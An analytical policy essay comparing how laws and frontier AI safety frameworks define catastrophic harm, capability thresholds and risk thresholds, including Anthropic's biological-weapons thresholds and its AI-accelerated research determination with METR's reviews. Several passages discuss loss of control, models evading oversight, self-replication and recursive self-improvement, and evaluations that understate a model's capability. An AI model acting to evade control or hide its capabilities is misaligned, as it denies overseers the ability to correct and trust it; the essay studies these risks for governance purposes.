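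Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that Representative Lori Trahan has revised the bill, and that Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original, has not formally joined the new version. They describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of three serious bills before Congress. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

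### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's reach and by its effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, without setting a threshold in deaths or euros. Companies can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply, and OpenAI publicly summarizes how it does so in its Frontier Governance Framework. The four types of risk in that framework are cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

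Because the same document also covers California's law, OpenAI now has two thresholds for severe harm. A single incident that killed 500 people would exceed the threshold in the Frontier Governance Framework but not the one in the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ, and says the Preparedness Framework describes its own approach to the most serious risks, which sometimes goes beyond the law. But the legal threshold for deaths is at least 40 times lower.

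### Three outcomes under each definition

The table applies each definition to the three invented outcomes.

| Definition | One $2 billion cyberattack | 10,000 deaths in separate conversations | Slow loss of human decision-making power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No, though OpenAI tracks the capability behind it | Unclear: above the severity line, but it may fail other criteria | Unclear: no deaths or costs to count, but self-improvement is one possible cause |
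| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Unclear: possibly as harmful manipulation | Unclear: possibly as manipulation or loss of control |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Probably, if it is global and lasting |
| California's SB 53 | Yes if the model acted without meaningful oversight or evaded control; probably not if a person directed it | No | No |
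| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Yes if the model acted alone; unclear if a person directed it, since the bill does not define "cyber weapon" | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it counts as large-scale | Unclear: an effect on public health, but not clearly one of the four types | Unclear: possibly as manipulation or loss of control |

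Even the cyberattack is less certain than it looks in the table. California's law and the federal bill count damage to property, while OpenAI's older framework counts any economic damage. If $700 million of the loss were destroyed data and equipment and the other $1.3 billion were sales lost while systems were down, the attack would cross the $1 billion line in the law and the bill only if lost sales are a loss of property. California's first drafters may have wanted a wider test, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a version that counted damage to "rights in money or property".

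The 10,000 deaths do not meet California's test because they come from many conversations rather than a single incident, and because bad advice is not one of the three behaviours on the list. To cover these deaths, legislators would have to remove the words "single incident" and also add bad advice to the list.

Whether the slow loss of power counts as a loss of control depends largely on how the term is defined. OpenAI defines it as being unable to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In the example, people might still be able to switch off every system, but doing so would stop hospitals, banks and power grids from working. The definition does not make clear whether people are still in control when shutting the systems down would do that much damage.

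### Whether harm should have to come from a single incident

One argument for the single-incident rule is that it makes causes easier to establish. Investigators can trace one cyberattack through server logs, but to attribute 10,000 scattered deaths to a chatbot, they would have to know how many of those people would have died anyway.

Suppose the chatbot has 800 million users, and it raises the number who die of the relevant causes each year from 80,000 to 90,000. If the transcripts don't help distinguish the deaths it caused from the others, the chance that it caused any particular death is one in nine. Every family that had to prove the chatbot was probably responsible would therefore lose, even though it caused 10,000 of the deaths.

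The total is easier to establish than any single case. Still, if the company randomly gave users either the faulty version or a corrected one, it would need to follow about 11 million people in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would also need death records it does not have. The difficulty of attribution is a reason to require better data. It does not make a single-incident rule necessary, because California's law already excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

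A second argument is that regulators can enforce rules about incidents because an incident has a date from which a deadline can run. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, California's deadline for reporting incidents is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die, and New York's is 72 hours. Harm that builds up over a year has no obvious date from which to count.

That is a good reason to tie emergency reports to incidents, but a weaker reason to define catastrophic risk that way, because the same definition also determines which risks a developer must plan for before any incident occurs. Regulators can also enforce limits that aren't tied to a specific incident. Aviation authorities set maximum failure rates per flight hour, and a legislature could set a threshold for deaths over any twelve-month period.

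The best argument for keeping "single incident" in the definition is that the number alone would cover too much. For a product with 800 million users, 50 deaths or serious injuries a year is one for every 16 million people. Almost anything used that widely, from a map app to a recipe site, probably contributes to that many accidents. If legislators deleted "single incident" and kept the number, nearly every popular model would count as a catastrophic risk, and the term would no longer distinguish the models that need special attention. Scattered harms also tend to come with scattered benefits. A chatbot that contributes to some injuries might also persuade 12,000 people to see a doctor in time, whereas a cyberattack brings its victims no such benefit.

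A higher line for accumulated harm, such as 5,000 deaths a year, would address most of this. The example chatbot would cross that line only if it contributed to the deaths of more than one in 160,000 users a year. Crossing it could require the developer to investigate and weigh the benefits, without the penalties that might follow a single disaster. The number would be arbitrary, but so is the current threshold of 50, which an earlier draft set at 100.

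A line of this kind would still miss the slow loss of decision-making power, because that loss would cause no deaths to count, however long the period. To cover it, a law would have to protect human control directly. The SAFE AI Act, one of the other bills that Hashim and colleagues describe, comes closest to doing this. It would let CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. These powers also concern the companies that develop AI, not the governments and businesses that hand decisions over to it.

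## How AI companies choose capability thresholds

A severity line describes harm in the world, but a developer testing an unreleased model has no deaths or damage to count, so it needs something to look for in the model itself. Frontier safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. By March 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the research blog of GovAI, which studies AI governance.

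### From a feared outcome to a threshold

Developers usually reason in five steps. They pick a threat scenario, which specifies who would cause the harm and how. They work out what stops those people now, describe the AI ability that would remove that barrier, and choose tests for the ability. Finally, they decide which safeguards a model with the ability needs. The table shows these steps for the two chemical and biological weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual models.

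| Step | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon and use it | A well-funded team designs and uses a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19 |
| Present barrier | They lack the expertise (implied by the definition) | They would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
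| Ability that removes it | The model can "significantly help" them | The model can "functionally substitute" for the specialist, from design to dissemination |
| Tests used so far | Quick tests of biological knowledge; a laboratory trial | Experts probing the model; a few automated design tasks |
| Anthropic's planned safeguards | Classifiers that block dangerous answers, vetting of exempt users, attempts to break the safeguards, security for the model | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses; advice to policymakers on detecting such threats |

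Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so the policy does not name them.

CB-2 is based on the assumption that scarce expertise is the main obstacle to a new weapon. If so, the model to watch for is one that can replace an expert. But some teams may already have a capable specialist and be stuck on one technique, which a model could supply while falling far short of replacing anyone. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary from August 2026, the blogger thezvi considers expert replacement a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that scenario.

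CB-1 is defined more loosely, and its scope depends largely on how "significantly" is interpreted. A model might save a student a week in the library, or it might let the student finish work they would otherwise have abandoned. thezvi is less worried by a 1.42-fold improvement, which one study found with models from 2025, than by help that lets people do what they previously could not do at all. Both kinds of help could count as significant, and the policy gives no figure to distinguish them.

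The definition of CB-2 helps guard against compounding by comparing what a team could do using the model with what it could do using the best AI models of 2023. Suppose each new model helped a weapons team 20% more than the last. After ten models, the help would have grown about sixfold. A developer would see that growth if it compared each model with the 2023 models, but would never see a large change if it compared each model only with its predecessor.

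### Which attackers count as realistic

A footnote to CB-2 describes the team Anthropic has in mind as having millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading international programmes. Anthropic says it is focusing on teams "that would be realistic for real-world threat actors". The word "realistic" therefore limits the threshold just as it limits a worst-case estimate for a single agent.

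A capability threshold has to assume some limit on the resources of the people using the model. A team with unlimited money and staff could build a novel weapon without AI, so no model would make a difference. A threshold defined for a lone amateur would assume too few resources, because only an extraordinarily capable model could reach it.

The limit still leaves out some real attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state can spend far more than millions of dollars. The threshold covers states in the sense that any model that enabled the team in the footnote would presumably enable a richer one too. But a state programme with good laboratories and many competent scientists needs less help, so it might succeed with a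 model well below CB-2.

Some states could plausibly recruit the specialists anyway, as Anthropic might argue, but if only a few hundred people in the world have the expertise, many of them will refuse to work on weapons. An earlier version of the policy dealt with this more directly through a threshold, added in March 2025, for models that could substantially improve what a moderately resourced state programme could develop.

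### Safeguards that did not reach everyone

A well-chosen threshold achieves little if its safeguards are not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. The company introduced classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging.

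Anthropic later had a model search every message the contractors had sent. Excluding those from Anthropic's own teams and deliberate tests, the search found 62 high-risk transcripts. Staff read them and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the harm was probably small. But many of the outside firms that recruited the contractors could not have screened out even the attackers described in CB-1, and Anthropic concluded that a malicious person could probably have been hired.

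Anthropic's February 2026 assessment rated the risk from its models as very low without considering these platforms. The company has since raised that rating to low. Its staff had described who might misuse the model and what they could do with it, but missed some of the ways to reach it.

### Scenario selection at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also starts from threats. The company analyses the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines "critical capability levels" as the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to such harm. The threats it listed included harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.

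Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 started with a short list of catastrophic outcomes. Meta then described threat scenarios that could lead to each outcome and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" any of those scenarios. Its criteria for putting an outcome on the list were nearly the same as OpenAI's for tracking a capability, so they had the same weakness with slow harms.

"Uniquely enable" is also a stricter standard than "significantly help". A model that halved the work a group needed to build a weapon would help significantly, but it would not uniquely enable the weapon if the group could have built it without the model. Two companies using these different standards could therefore get the same test results for the same scenario and disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

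Companies also drop scenarios from their policies. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, no longer included radiological and nuclear weapons. It also didn't mention cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund point out that the policy gives no explanation, and suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to lead to catastrophe. thezvi understands that argument but finds the exclusion of cyberattacks odd. If companies gave a written reason for each exclusion, as proposed earlier for rejected scenarios, outsiders could judge whether the reason still holds after an event such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

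### From safety levels to risk reports

The first version of Anthropic's policy, released in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. When it released version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described these requirements as if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain capability level, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, or pause if it could not introduce them in time. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, expecting to define them when it understood more.

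In October 2024 the company began calling the ability a capability threshold and using ASL only for the safeguards. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because they might miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. Staff instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

Anthropic's original policy required a sixfold safety margin so that a model would not pass a threshold between rounds of tests. Anthropic dropped this requirement because its methods could not predict such margins with confidence, as it acknowledges on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also reports there that some early evaluations left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. A model that looks safe in such a test may be capable of more than it showed.

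Anthropic also downgraded one threshold in 2024. Originally, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic decided that this level of capability did not justify them, and made it a "checkpoint" that would prompt further tests. The change was arguably a sensible correction of a bad guess, but it also showed that a threshold could move as models approached it.

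ASL-3, which Anthropic activated for relevant models in May 2025, was the first serious test of the scheme. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), from the same month, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which includes protecting models from theft by well-resourced attackers. One reason for the split is that a single company may be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes its own highest security standard as "currently not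 possible". Another reason is that a company that paused alone might let less careful developers take the lead.

Williams and Freund add that declaring a model had crossed a threshold would have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Any rule that imposes a large penalty for crossing a single threshold creates this problem, and it is worse when the people who would bear the penalty also interpret the tests.

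Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi accuses the company of breaking promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if competitors did not match them. Williams and Freund agree that there was an escape clause, but note that many readers took the promise to pause as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

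They came to view the change more favourably, mainly because of the new Risk Reports. Every three to six months, Anthropic now has to publish an assessment of the risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. The reports are more informative than a statement of whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they constrain Anthropic less, because it can report a high risk and carry on.

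### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's other reason for the rewrite was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, a problem it calls the "zone of ambiguity". Its models had started passing most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either.

The reason is that the two results of a knowledge test are not equally informative. Nobody can help build a weapon without knowing the relevant biology, so a model that fails is probably harmless. A model that passes may still be unable to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten is dangerous, that every dangerous model passes, and that 80% of harmless ones do too. The chance that a model which passes is dangerous is then

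$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8} \approx 12\%$$

Passing the test raised the estimate from 10% to 12%, whereas failing would have reduced it to zero. Such tests were useful while models failed them, but developers learn almost nothing from them once every new model passes.

More realistic tests take longer. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available, so a company that releases a model every few months will have laboratory evidence only about older ones.

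Anthropic applied the safeguards even though it was unsure whether the threshold had been crossed. This is sensible when the safeguards are not too burdensome, and it makes the exact position of the threshold less important. But the uncertainty undermined another purpose of the policy. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and "we cannot rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for asking them to take on large burdens.

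The same difficulty now arises with CB-2. In its report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the next version, Mythos 5.1, did not cross the threshold either.

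According to The Next Web, the CB-2 threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and Anthropic changed this to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The change took effect on 26 May 2026, before the report on Mythos 5. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it hard to conclude that Mythos 5 was below the threshold, because a model that can "significantly uplift" a well-resourced team sounds very much like one that can "significantly help" it.

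Anthropic says it revised the threshold because the new wording better matches the threat it is concerned about. This reason has some merit, since almost any good research assistant helps a scientist significantly, and a threshold that every strong model crosses no longer distinguishes between them. The company also kept strict biological safeguards on the public version of the model, so the practical effect may have been small. But the revision came just as models were reaching the old threshold, which is when a company has the most to gain from changing it. Outsiders cannot tell from the new text alone whether Anthropic was correcting the threshold or changing it for its own convenience.

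thezvi draws the conclusion that thresholds are now serious but not literal. If a model technically crosses one and seems harmless, thezvi expects a company to change the threshold. If a model is plainly dangerous but technically below it, thezvi expects the company to act as though the model had crossed. On this view the company's judgment is doing the work, and the if-then rule adds little. thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes loosen a rule, but wants them to need much stronger grounds for doing so while a release is pending.

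*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an assessment by outside researchers, agrees with Anthropic that the model is probably below CB-2 but criticizes the evidence. Anthropic's conclusion depends mainly on experts, possibly fewer than ten, who found that the model lacked strategic judgment and original ideas. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated task, designing RNA sequences, the reviewers estimate that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so its score may understate its ability. Anthropic has not disclosed any third-party check of this part of its assessment, although it gave outside groups access for other risks.

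### Limits on ability and limits on probability

A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to replace a leading weapons specialist. Whoever sets it has to believe that a model above that level would make a catastrophe unacceptably likely, but the rule doesn't specify how much risk is too much. A risk threshold does, by setting a maximum acceptable probability for a given harm. For example, a model might cross a risk threshold if it raised the yearly chance of a pandemic-scale attack by more than one in 10,000.

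Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They considered risk thresholds more principled, because harm is what ultimately matters, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. The same year, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, urged Anthropic to attach verifiable risk thresholds to its safety levels, drawing on the limits other industries set for accidents that kill many people.

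Experts have not agreed on what the numbers should be. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose 2025 meeting produced the proposal to define tiers by expected harm, also ran a survey that year, and its work found no consensus on how to justify any specific threshold. This is a problem for both approaches. A company that cannot defend "one in 10,000" also cannot explain why its capability threshold is in the right place, though the missing justification is harder to see with a capability threshold.

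The usual objection to numerical limits is false precision. An assessor who writes "one in 10,000" may have no better evidence than one who writes "low", but the number looks like a measurement. General Electric's figure for failed reactor shutdowns is an example.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report allows a test of the objection, because it estimates the steps towards a CB-2 catastrophe. As thezvi summarises it, the report gives each threat actor a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than Covid-19, and the resulting weapon a 5% to 20% chance per decade of being used, on purpose or by accident. Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives

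$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = \frac{1}{200{,}000} \qquad 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = \frac{1}{500}$$

for each actor. With ten such actors, the total would be between about one in 20,000 and one in 50 per decade. Those are also the lowest and highest overall estimates that thezvi reports.

The high estimate is 400 times the low one. If a regulator had set the limit at one in 1,000 per decade, the low estimate would be 20 times below it and the high estimate 20 times above. A risk threshold would therefore have left Anthropic just as unsure whether it was over the limit.

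Even so, the numbers are more useful than a label. If both ends of the range are equally likely to be right, the average is about one in 100, and almost all of that comes from the high end. Critics can also dispute individual numbers, which evidence could change. thezvi argues that large states are much more likely to make an attempt than the estimate allows, that the chance of success depends on how much help AI provides, and that the estimated chance of use is far too low given the history of accidents.

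As in the climate debate, rough numbers can be enough for a decision. According to the Risk Report, a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. One in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year, a fifth of that chance, so the expected damage would still be at least $40 billion a year. Safeguards can prevent only the part of this damage that AI adds, but if AI added even a tenth, they would be worth up to $4 billion a year, and a classifier that cost much less than that would be a good purchase.

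The risk ratings "low" and "very low" are hard to use. thezvi does not think they have a strict definition. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI systems from "very low" to "low" to reflect uncertainty, while maintaining that its arguments probably still supported "very low". A reader cannot tell from this whether the estimated probability doubled or rose a hundredfold.

The false-precision objection is a good reason not to let a single number decide a release, but not a good reason to withhold a range if the company shows how it got there. With current evidence, the arrangement Koessler and colleagues recommended seems about right, provided companies publish the risk estimate behind each capability threshold. Anthropic has partly done this for novel weapons, although it chose the threshold before it published the estimate.

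### Who makes the judgments

Every step depends on the judgment of people at the company, who choose the scenario, decide what the main barrier is, interpret words such as "significantly", and decide whether a handful of experts have tested the model well enough. At Anthropic, internal specialists draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether it is adequate. The same two people propose changes to the policy. The board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

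The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold can also propose moving it. The board is a check on them, but its members are also responsible for running the company. The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the report's public version omits important information. The Trust can request a review at other times, but it had not done so when Anthropic published its August report.

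A company's staff know its models best, and few outside organisations have the expertise and access to test them. That explains why staff should run the tests, but it is less clear why they should also make the final judgement about what the results mean. As a modest improvement, the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suggest giving an independent assessor all the private evidence and letting them publish a conclusion.

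### Whether anyone adds up the risks

Like permission tiers, thresholds handle totals poorly. Each covers one kind of ability in one model, so a model can be just below several thresholds without triggering any, even though the abilities may combine. CB-2 covers what a team could do using "the model", from designing an agent to spreading it. A team might use one company's model for the design and another's for the formulation, and neither model would have to cross the threshold.

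Risk Reports partly deal with this. Anthropic has to assess the remaining risk from each threat and give an overall assessment, and each report covers all of its public models together. But verbal ratings can't be added together. The August report rated the risk as low for misaligned systems, automated research and biological weapons. If these risks are independent, they come to about three in 1,000 if "low" means one in 1,000, but to nearly 6%, which few people would call low, if it means one in 50.

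The total harm across companies is even harder to address. Suppose five developers offer models that would help a weapons team equally well. Each can correctly argue that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, because the team would use one of the other four. If all five act on this argument, all five models stay available. The torturers in Parfit's Harmless Torturers thought experiment can reason the same way.

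Anthropic calls such reasoning marginal risk analysis and places conditions on it. If the industry as a whole poses a high risk and the company relies partly on this argument to proceed, it must describe its competitors' models and safeguards and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk, even if they add little to the risk others already pose. These rules make the argument harder to use quietly, but they do not limit the total risk.

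A limit on the total would work like the one British regulators applied to Concorde. Suppose society would accept a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, and there were five developers with four threat scenarios each. An equal division would allow each developer one in 20,000 per scenario:

$$\frac{10^{-3}}{5 \times 4} = 5 \times 10^{-5}$$

The estimates for novel weapons are too rough to check a limit that small. Somebody must also choose the total to be divided, and a company has no authority to choose it for its competitors or the public. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators had the most legitimacy to choose it.

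## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

A regulator that divided a risk budget among developers would still have to keep up with their models. That gets harder if AI speeds up AI research, because each model helps build a better one, which then helps more with the next. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for this compounding, and in November 2026 the company disclosed that it had met the threshold.

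### Replacing researchers or doubling the pace

The threshold covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only whether AI could do this in AI research, because it considers this field easier to assess and thinks that faster progress in AI could make the other threats develop very quickly.

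One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.

The other way to meet the threshold is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, capabilities improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That rate must also be twice the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

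The acceleration test is needed because research could speed up greatly while people still do part of it. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility. METR agreed that the risk was very low at the time, but thought the report's evidence, which included a small survey of staff, could not establish this.

Anthropic revised the test on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for its next risk report. Under the revised wording, AI could double the pace of progress compared with what it would have been without AI, and still not meet the threshold. This would happen if good ideas were getting harder to find and progress would otherwise have fallen to half its old rate, but AI tools kept it at the old rate. Anthropic argues that these two effects might continue to cancel out. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement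 (RSI), in which AI systems build ever better successors, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### How ninefold progress becomes 81-fold

The policy illustrates a doubled rate with a measure called the effective scale-up, which combines growth in computing power with gains in the efficiency of algorithms. In its example, both triple in a normal year. Doubling the rate means fitting two normal years into one:

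$$3 \times 3 = 9 \qquad 9 \times 9 = 81$$

Doubling the rate of progress takes more than doubling the yearly scale-up, because progress of this kind multiplies. Twice the normal scale-up would be 18-fold in a year, which is only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

The policy warns that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the pace of progress. If computing power keeps tripling each year regardless of what researchers do, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. For a combined 81-fold gain in one year, algorithms would need to become 27 times as efficient (3 × 27 = 81). At the normal rate of tripling each year, that would take three years (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), so algorithmic progress would have to run three times as fast as normal.

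Doubling researchers' productivity will not triple the rate of algorithmic progress, and may not even double it, because researchers still have to wait for computing time to run experiments and tend to find the easy improvements first. If the rate grew with the square root of productivity (a relationship invented for illustration), researchers would have to become nine times as productive to triple it.

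Anthropic's internal figures show a similar gap. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, staff said the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that the models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

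### Estimates close to two

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of 15 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the report's finding that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had led to the faster progress of 2025, but believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining it.

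The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below a factor of two and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also considered it plausible that the company had exceeded a factor of two overall.

METR read the private version and calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, which METR described as an early warning. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

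On the same day, METR published a wider assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing in October. Most of the team thought Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In their main analysis, they used an index that combines many benchmarks and estimated a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

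METR subjectively estimated that AI probably accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October, but Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the same assessment and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

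### The determination in the share prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and what it told investors about the threshold changed between versions of its prospectus. Zinner compared the first version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, with two later ones. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the 2 November version, it admitted that this had already occurred and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

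On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall pace of research, not on what it had observed in current models. The new version also removed a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

One day earlier, Anthropic had published its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing the research staff. Zinner points out that both documents can be right, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

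The prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic means, or how much acceleration it expects and when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. It is also hard to judge the statement by Anthropic's incentives. Declaring the threshold met invites demands for costly safeguards, and this makes the statement more believable. But a company selling shares may also want investors to think its research is speeding up, even if it tells them so in a risk warning.

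### Reviews and safeguards after the determination

Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to slow down. The policy lists what the company plans to do at this level:

- run ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- assess systematically whether its models have dangerous tendencies
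- become better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try
- publish risk reports on this work, with at least one external reviewer

Anthropic had already completed one of these before the determination. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company met the goal of breaking its own safeguards, using an automated system aimed at its biological weapons classifiers. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone, include controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass.

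Two days after the disclosure, Zinner had found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. The same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He described Anthropic's embedded outside evaluators and other recent actions as first steps towards following such rules voluntarily.

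The policy's firmer duties may not apply yet. The duty to seek an outside review, for example, applies only once a model is "highly capable", meaning that the model itself has crossed the threshold. If only expected future models cross it, Anthropic could argue that no existing model is highly capable. The company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but a finding about the overall trend does not clearly trigger this duty. The next full risk report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last.

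One commitment applies before a model is developed. If Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will seldom have such evidence, so this commitment is likely to matter less than it first appears.

### Measuring a process that speeds up

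This threshold is difficult to apply. Suppose, for example, that every generation of models represents the same amount of progress. The first takes 12 months to build, and each model shortens the work on the next by 20%.

| Generation | Months to build | Pace compared with the first | Average pace over the last three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 1.00 | |
| 2 | 9.6 | 1.25 | |
| 3 | 7.7 | 1.56 | 1.23 |
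| 4 | 6.1 | 1.95 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 2.44 | 1.92 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 3.05 | 2.40 |

A company might sensibly average the pace of progress over three model generations so that one unusual model does not distort the result. But by the time the average passes twice the original pace, the current pace is already three times the original. Benchmark scores also lag, because they arrive after researchers have done the work that produced the model. They may also become less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

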